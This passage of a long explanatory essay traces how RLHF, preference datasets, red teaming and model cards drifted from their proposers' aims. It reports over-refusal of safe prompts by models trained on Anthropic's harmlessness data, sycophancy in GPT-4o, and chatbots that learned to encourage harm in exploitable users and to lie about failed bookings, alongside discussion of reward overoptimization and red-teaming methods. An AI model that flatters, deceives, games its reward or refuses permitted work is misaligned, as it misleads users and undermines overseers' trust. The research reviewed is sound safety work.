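At the start, π and ρ are the same model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a and halves the probability of b, then with β at 0.1 the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The language model's own probabilities replace the reward model's scores.

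The loss depends on ρ, so the choice of starting model matters. Ideally, the starting model is the fine-tuned model that wrote the answers. For their summarisation test, Rafailov and colleagues had a similar model, already trained on human-written summaries. They had none for Anthropic's data, so they first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open base model, on the chosen replies alone. This reduced the mismatch between the model and the data by making the replies more typical of the model's output.

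This step is convenient because one free download supplies the data for both stages of training, and nobody has to write demonstrations. But Rafailov and colleagues describe the label in Anthropic's data as marking the "human-preferred response". For the harmlessness conversations, that is true only in the sense that workers found the other reply worse. They also had GPT-4 judge the trained models' replies for helpfulness, so the test would not have shown whether the models had become more harmful.

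### Whether the imitation step counts as drift

The best defence of the recipe is that imitation is only the first stage. Developers don't have to release the intermediate model, and the comparisons that follow train it away from the rejected replies. Anthropic was worried about harmful chatbots, and a harmful intermediate model may not lead to a harmful chatbot.

However, the next stage doesn't undo the first. It makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one and penalises movement away from the model that has just learned to imitate the chosen replies. When both replies are bad, the model learns to produce the less bad one and then to favour it over the worse one, without a good reply to learn from at either stage.

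Using the harmlessness data for the imitation step therefore goes against both the wording of Anthropic's warning and the reason for it. The objection to imitating the helpfulness data is much weaker, because workers picked those replies for being good. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) describes using only the helpfulness data, with a third of it for supervised fine-tuning. This goes against the warning's wording but avoids the replies that made the warning necessary. Leaving out the harmlessness data carries a different risk, because Bai and colleagues had found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harm.

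The uncertain date limits criticism of Rafailov and colleagues. They departed from a recommendation in the 2022 paper, but it isn't clear that they violated an explicit prohibition.

Bianchi and colleagues used this kind of material differently. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's companion red-teaming dataset, discarded the original replies and had GPT-3.5 write safe ones, which they checked by hand. This was a reasoned adaptation, because they identified what was wrong with the replies and replaced them. Adding a few hundred of these examples to ordinary instruction data made models substantially safer, but adding too many made models refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

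### What models learn from the data

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three base models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films, only sound dangerous.

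| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
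| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Their output became less toxic. When GPT-2 continued each toxic text 25 times, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 54% after training on the helpfulness data alone and 16% after training on the full dataset. The other two models improved less.

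On these measures, training on the full dataset did not make the models more harmful than training on helpfulness data alone. But the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can also appear when a model says it doesn't understand. The Pythia model trained on the full dataset, for example, apologised and said it didn't understand when asked about the process for terminating a contract. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, and in 0.1% of answers from the one trained only on helpfulness data. Some of the apparent safety is therefore probably the same confusion found in 44.5% of the chosen replies.

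Refusal rates also varied with the group mentioned. The auditors put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts. The full GPT-2 model refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Broadly, the model refused more often for terms common in the harmlessness data, where many prompts are racist provocations, than for terms common in the helpfulness data.

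The filtered models support this explanation. Removing about 4% of the training examples lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every identity term. But on XSTest as a whole, it didn't help Pythia, and all three models refused fewer unsafe prompts. The auditors stress that they built the filtered version to test their explanation and don't recommend it as an improved dataset.

They chose small, old models so that any safety behaviour would come from this dataset and not from earlier safety training. This makes the cause clearer, but it also makes the size of the effect harder to apply to current models, especially as Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models handled a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better.

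The experiment can't settle the dispute over imitation either, because every model went through one round of fine-tuning on the chosen replies. Chehbouni and colleagues included this step because they were following Rafailov's procedure, which earlier work had reported performed best on this data. Although they were looking for faults in the dataset, they never mention Anthropic's warning against such training.

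### What citing papers kept

The audit also gives some direct evidence that a caveat can be lost when later papers cite the work. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite the 2022 paper, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety. Half of the 100 mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", and treated it as a consequence of making a model safe. The auditors object that Bai and colleagues had presented it as a limitation of their data.

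This criticism of the citing papers is only partly fair, because the original paper makes both points. Bai and colleagues write in their introduction that "Helpfulness and harmlessness often stand in opposition to each other". They explain in a footnote and in later sections that their way of collecting data made the conflict worse. A reader who stopped after the introduction would come away with roughly what the citing papers say. The citing papers' claims about the alignment tax are harder to excuse, since one of the 2022 paper's main findings was that large models had essentially no alignment tax.

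The survey is also weaker evidence about use than about citation. The auditors list only 16 of the papers as using the data, eight for safety work and eight to test training methods. The ranking favours highly cited work, so it also includes general surveys and technical reports, where there is little reason to discuss how one dataset was collected. And the auditors tracked the caveat about the trade-off, so the survey can't show how many people knew of the warning against supervised training.

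At least one recent paper, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), keeps the most important detail, correctly stating that workers in the harmlessness conversations selected the more harmful reply. The paper reports using the dataset with a much newer base model, Qwen3-8B.

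## ChatGPT in April 2025: training on users' ratings

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings, alongside other signals, to train an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Unlike the contractors who trained InstructGPT, these users had no instructions and were judging answers to their own questions.

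### When a higher score means a worse answer

Researchers had known for years that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse. Stiennon and colleagues, who helped develop RLHF, tested this in 2020. They trained several summarisation models against the same reward model, let some move much further from the starting model than others, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, the higher the reward model scored the summaries, the less people liked them.

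This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the shape of the decline. All three were at OpenAI and two had co-written the InstructGPT paper, but here they were studying an existing method. Asking people to judge every version would have cost too much, so a large reward model from the InstructGPT project stood in for the human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and language models then trained against the smaller ones. The researchers treated the large model's score as true quality. Under reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

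true score = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the model. The starting model scores 0, and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment (this β is not the penalty weight in the RLHF formula). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The true score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls back to 0 when d is about 12.2. Further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. The score given by the smaller reward model keeps rising throughout.

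Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in training without a reward model.

Gao and colleagues measured only how far a reward model departs from its raters' choices. They said their main limitation was not measuring a second gap, between what raters choose and what people actually want. For instance, a rater may pick an answer that only looks right. Even a reward model that predicted thumbs-up clicks perfectly would not close this second gap.

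### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined that second gap. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they too were studying RLHF rather than proposing it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used those features to predict which reply the worker had chosen. Agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

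They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Users who rate answers to their own questions often do hold them, so their ratings are probably even less reliable.

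The evidence that RLHF itself causes sycophancy is more mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every post-trained model showed this behaviour. This suggests that post-training causes it, though not necessarily the RLHF stage.

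The closest warning came in November 2024, five months before the update, from Williams, Carroll and colleagues, who hadn't proposed RLHF either. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use, and rated the chatbot well for encouraging it. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

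When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues about their personality and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It treated everyone else properly, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding safety data to the training, including Anthropic's dataset, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful encouragement. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

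Other language models played the users, and the researchers had designed some of them to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real product.

### Five days in April

The main account of the incident is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

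Before launch, the new version generally did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good test results. It launched the new version because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

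The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

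Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Their reporting supports most of OpenAI's account but conflicts with it on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss that problem. Four employees said the version had done well partly because users were more likely to come back to it every day.

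### How an extra signal can tip the balance

OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes, not only the user ratings, "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher when w is above one third.

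Now suppose that the developers add a third signal for up-to-date information, on which both answers score 0.7.

| Primary signal | User ratings | Up-to-date information | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | none | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 30% | none | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | none | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In the last row, user ratings have only 30% of the weight, and the new signal scores both answers equally. The flattering answer still wins because adding the new signal reduced the weight of the primary one. A developer who tested each change separately could miss this.

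OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler explanation, teams at the company found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. But OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. A signal that OpenAI added in April can't explain flattery in a model from March, but earlier use of ratings might, since OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company normally teaches its models.

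### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some versions early and publish known limitations even for small updates. It planned to change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more, but it didn't promise to stop training on users' ratings.

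OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the sycophancy measurements in August. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would have stopped the launch, so outsiders can't tell how strict the promised standard was.

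OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This addresses the problem directly, but the score is another proxy, and the offline results could overstate the improvement if the same scorer produced them. Researchers also largely disagree on what to measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that current research doesn't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

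An October 2025 update addressed how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. It also introduces new test sets, including one on emotional reliance. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a Stanford team judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

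The people most at risk are a small share of users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at ChatGPT's size is 560,000 people. Such a small share of users would hardly change the average rating in an A/B test, however much a model harmed them.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained that GPT-5, the safer model, lacked the personality they had become attached to. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and on 14 October Altman announced a version that would behave more like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also still used user preferences in training. According to the GPT-5 system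 card, the router that chooses which model answers each question learns partly from which responses users prefer.

Meta was more cautious with similar signals, even though it was training its social chatbots to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of these chatbots, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The developers built models to predict users' reactions, but used only the predictions of whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used these two predictions only to select example answers for fine-tuning, and said that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning was an open research question.

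Even so, they over-optimised once. A reward model trained on user traffic gave version 12 a 70.7% win rate over the previous version, but one of their two measures of actual engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. Afterwards they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that the case would bring chatbot sycophancy before a jury. OpenAI released the update two weeks after Raine died, so if sycophancy contributed to his death, it came from an earlier version.

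More suits followed in 2026. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes one by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, and that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. These are allegations, and none of this reporting includes a finding by a court or regulator about training on users' ratings.

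### How far this was drift

None of the early RLHF papers told developers not to train on users' ratings. Stiennon and colleagues' advice to involve people affected by the technology even lends the practice some support, although they meant hired raters. They also hoped that RLHF would improve on systems that optimise rough proxies, such as YouTube recommendations that promote clickbait. A thumbs-up click is more like such a proxy than a trained rater's comparison, so training on it goes against part of the method's purpose. But they never made avoiding such proxies a condition of using RLHF.

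The warnings from Sharma and Williams were more specific. They show that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, but they aren't limits set by RLHF's proposers.

Ziegler's 2019 warning against evaluating a model with the same people who trained it fits the incident better. OpenAI had followed that warning for InstructGPT. In April 2025, the company trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks from ChatGPT users, then relied on an A/B test whose measures also included users' thumbs-up clicks. Even if no user took part in both, a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well on that test.

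OpenAI's expert testers were an independent check, but by its own account the company overruled them because users had responded well. This is drift in conditions, even if the other changes in the update caused most of the flattery.

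## Red teaming: from a way of finding flaws to evidence of safety

The expert testers whom OpenAI overruled in April 2025 were judging how a model felt to use. Red teamers instead act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. If they succeed, they have found a flaw, but it is much less clear what anyone has learned if they don't. This matters because companies and governments now cite red teaming as a reason to trust AI.

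### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the colour to the Cold War, when members of the US military played the Soviet side in simulations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers and officials to question the assumptions behind a plan, so a military red team could start work before there was anything to attack.

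Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers and look for weaknesses in classified systems. Later teams also tested whether an intruder could get into a building or talk employees into helping. The teams produced lists of weaknesses to repair. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites the security researchers Wood and Duggan, who stressed that red teaming "is not an audit" and feared that people would share less information about possible vulnerabilities if they treated it as one.

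### What the proposers wrote

Brundage, Avin and colleagues suggested red teaming for AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They expected it to be generally useful, but listed as an open question whether it could find most serious vulnerabilities or whether there were too many ways to attack.

Brundage and other researchers went further in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. They defined a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. They wrote that existing approaches were insufficient for the "unknown unknowns" of AI. They still thought that knowing a company had a red team could make its safety claims more trustworthy, provided that "effective red teaming practices exist and are demonstrably employed". In a footnote, they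 added that pooling red teaming across organisations might make their methods too alike and create a false sense of security.

An early proposal had already offered red teaming as evidence of safety, so using it that way isn't drift in itself. But the proposal required that others be able to see that the red teaming was effective. This was hard to achieve at the time because, as *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) points out, most AI red teams worked inside large industry and government labs.

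In 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used one language model to write test questions for another, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag harmful answers. They wanted to prevent oversights like the one that forced Microsoft to withdraw its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its launch in 2016. They described their approach as "one component alongside many other techniques".

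*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) explains why red teaming can miss flaws. An adversary needs only one attack to work, while a red team has to defend against all of them. A classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation. When the researchers had models hold whole conversations, offensive replies tended to become more common in later turns, so a test of single replies would have missed some of them.

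For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each with four levels of protection. The researchers called their data incomplete because the range of possible harms is "unknown and unbounded". For example, the models had learned partly from Python code, but none of the attacks they saw asked for harmful code. In their own informal tests, the researchers also found successful kinds of attack that weren't in the dataset. And when a model gave dangerous-sounding technical instructions, the crowdworkers may not have known enough to judge them. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic called red teaming "one useful tool".

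Ganguli and colleagues also wanted to measure how safe their models were, which proved harder than finding flaws. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks and often disagreed with each other and with the original worker about which had succeeded. Their agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

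The study's best-known result is that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. That trend appears in scores from a preference model, and RLHF had trained the same models to raise those scores, so they were bound to do well on this measure. The result may still be right, but the workers' own ratings of how well their attacks succeeded showed no clear trend with size.

### What a clean result can show

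Suppose a model fails on a share p of all prompts of a certain kind, and testers try n prompts of that kind, chosen independently. The chance that they see no failure at all is:

(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.3% and n is 1,000, this chance is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. The general rule comes from setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

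p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

At a rate of 0.3%, a product that answers a million such prompts a day would fail up to 3,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million clean tests. An attacker needs far fewer attempts to find a failure. If the failure rate is 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

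Even this modest guarantee depends on assumptions that red teaming often breaks:

- **The tests are independent.** Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused one template with small changes, and about 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. Suppose 1,000 prompts are really 100 ideas in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together. Then n is 100, and the limit is 3%.
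- **The graders notice every failure.** If they miss half of them, 1,000 clean tests only show that the rate is below about 0.6%.
- **The tests cover the right kind of input.** A thousand clean conversations about crime don't limit the failure rate for computer code, for which n is still zero.

Red teams rarely fail to find flaws. Anthropic's workers thought they had succeeded in about 35% of their attacks. Developers usually try to fix what the team finds and then test again. If the second round reuses the first round's prompts, the 3/n rule no longer applies, because the developers have already tried to fix the model's responses to those prompts. If that round finds no flaws, it shows that the known flaws are gone but provides little evidence about flaws nobody has found.

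### How red teaming became a public reassurance

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The practice spread quickly. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to help test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That summer, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States, tried to make the largest language models produce harmful content. The organisers let in novices and even children, so the participants were much more varied than most company teams. But each participant had time for only one short session, which favoured problems they could find quickly.

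Companies also began mentioning red teaming in product launches. OpenAI featured it prominently on the page announcing Sora, its video generator, in early 2024. Gillespie and colleagues write that developers present red teaming as proof of their public responsibility, and that it reassures the public, governments and investors. These mentions are weak evidence of drift in claims, because mentioning red teaming isn't the same as claiming that a product is safe. But they do invite trust, and according to the 2020 report, that trust depends on seeing that the red teaming was effective. Readers can't judge this if a company says only that it did red teaming.

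President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This is close to the 2020 definition but leaves out plans and organisations. The order directed federal agencies to write guidelines for red-team tests as a way of "assessing and managing" the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI models. It also required developers of models that posed a serious national risk to share their test results.

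Feffer and colleagues object that the definition left the important questions open, including who should do the testing, which risks testers should look for, how they should report those risks, and whether red teaming is enough by itself. The order is no longer in force, so the definition and the duty to share results no longer apply.

The EU's AI Act requires documented adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. This comes closer to the 2020 condition than a launch page does, because a regulator can examine what the testers did, but a clean result still doesn't prove that a model is safe.

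### Six exercises under one name

Feffer and colleagues searched for reports and news stories to find out what companies do when they say they have red-teamed a model. They found six exercises with enough public detail to compare. Four were company tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, Claude 2 and DeepMind's Gopher, and the other two were the DEF CON event and the 2022 Anthropic study. The exercises differed in purpose, the system tested, the testers and their resources, and what happened afterwards.

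| What differed | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Specific risks to national security | Any "harmful" behaviour |
| Rounds of testing | One | Several, with early results guiding later ones |
| Testers | Crowdworkers or conference visitors | Hand-picked experts, or other language models |
| Time | 30 to 50 minutes per task | Six to seven months before release |
| Published findings | All 38,961 attacks | No specific examples |

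These choices affect what a team finds. Crowdworkers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so the harder subjects might have gone untested. Experts chose different risks and examined them in more detail.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. That would be acceptable if the developers had fixed the problems first, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they had, because companies described their fixes vaguely or not at all. Full costs weren't published for any of the six. The researchers also suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants to launch, while external teams lack the power to stop one. Some developers now place outside assessors inside the company.

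Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). Of these, 69 dealt only with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that everyone considers unacceptable, such as leaking private data. The researchers think the first category gets too much attention, but they include bomb-making instructions in it because some people find them acceptable in some contexts. Many readers would probably put them in the second, which would make the imbalance look smaller. Two papers, including *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), fit neither category because they start without a fixed definition of harm and develop one during testing.

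The phrase "security theater" in the paper's title refers to measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues apply it fairly narrowly, writing that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", and they accept that companies may be using it effectively in private. Their six cases came from information made public by early 2024, so they can't represent the whole industry. They want developers to use red teaming alongside audits and impact assessments, much as the researchers who proposed model cards wanted adversarial testing used alongside the cards. They also ask red teams to list the important risks they knowingly left untested, so that readers know which risks a clean result doesn't cover.

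### Which harms, and which system

A red team can only test for harms that someone has thought of. Gillespie and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft Research, compare this to the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful. The engineers noticed some problems easily and underestimated others, especially those facing women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful or whether their teams are the right people to judge it.

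Employment conditions also affect what the public learns. Employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns publicly. Companies increasingly outsource the work, often overseas, which makes it harder to see who does it and under what conditions. Gillespie and colleagues worry about psychological harm to red teamers, because content moderators suffered from similar work for years before the harm got much attention. Their essay is an argument based on earlier research rather than a new study, and it uses no internal information from Microsoft.

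Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teamers mostly test a finished model and pay too little attention to the product around it, the people who use it and the organisation that decided to build it. They would start red teaming before development, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. They also think AI teams ignore decades of experience in computer security, including established ways of ranking vulnerabilities, coordinating repairs and monitoring a system after release.

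This criticism has some support in the early proposals, since the 2020 definition covered plans and organisations as well as technical systems. But the two 2022 papers narrowed it before later adopters did. Both were about harmful text from a model, and the Anthropic researchers wrote that they hadn't explored other uses of language models, such as recommendation systems. A company that tests only its chatbot's answers is doing roughly what those papers describe. It would be drifting from their stated limits if it presented the result as a test of the whole product.

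### What red teamers say about their employers

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most worked for technology companies or universities, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Red teaming usually began after the developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive changes and delays. One interviewee had tested a weather forecasting system and found that his team could interrupt its core functions. The defending team could not fix this, and managers ordered the testers to stop. Another said that on the fifth day of testing his boss had hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

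Some organisations did only what regulators required. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms to see whether it would repeat any of them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but aimed to be "the second least". Another problem was that testers who worked closely with developers, and knew how they had trained the model, tended to look for flaws in places the developers had already thought about.

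Red teams were often small and junior. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most employers offered no formal psychological support to testers who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic material. At one company, women gradually took over the testing of AI-generated pornography, partly because managers considered them less likely to quit.

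The study can't show how common any of this is, because the sample is small, some participants recruited others, and the researchers relied on interviewees' own accounts. The lists of sensitive terms also reflect Chinese regulation. Even so, interviews like these are valuable because drift in conditions usually happens where outsiders can't see it. A company could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed the weather system without mentioning that managers had stopped the test. That would not meet the 2020 report's condition that red teaming be effective as well as carried out.

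### The case for red teaming

Red teaming does find flaws. In all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that an internal red team can run far more tests than an outsider, search the training data for private information the model might leak, and have the developers fix the model before release.

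Red-team results can also make models safer directly. Ganguli and colleagues used their workers' attacks to train the preference model, then used it to select the least harmful of 16 possible replies. Models with this safeguard were harder to attack than those without it, according to both the workers' ratings and the preference model's scores. They still weren't perfectly safe, and they often avoided harm by being evasive. The researchers published enough for others to check how well the safeguard worked.

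In a more recent example, Ren and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose team tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, including how it coped with heavy traffic and poor connections. The first results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements for release. She described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Her team's job was to report problems and how to fix them, and in this case it found them in time for the developers to act.

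Companies have commercial reasons to take such findings seriously. Business customers want chatbots that don't invent facts or embarrass them, and Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the first company to offer reliably well-behaved products could capture the market. These incentives count against the view that red teaming is mainly for show, at least for flaws that customers would notice. Companies have less commercial reason to look for harms that fall on other people.

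The breadth of the term has probably helped it spread. Feffer and colleagues call red teaming a valuable "big-tent idea" that covers both crowdworkers looking for insults and specialists looking for threats to national security. In an expert survey they cite, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that labs trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Such a recommendation is easier to agree on when it doesn't specify what the teams would do. But when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for public comments on red teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted more concrete guidance.

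## Model cards: from two pages of test results to the long system card

Red teams find faults in a model, but its users learn about those faults only if the developer writes them down. Model cards began as an attempt to make this routine. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of what it is for, how well it works and for whom it works less well. Eight of the nine researchers were at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019.

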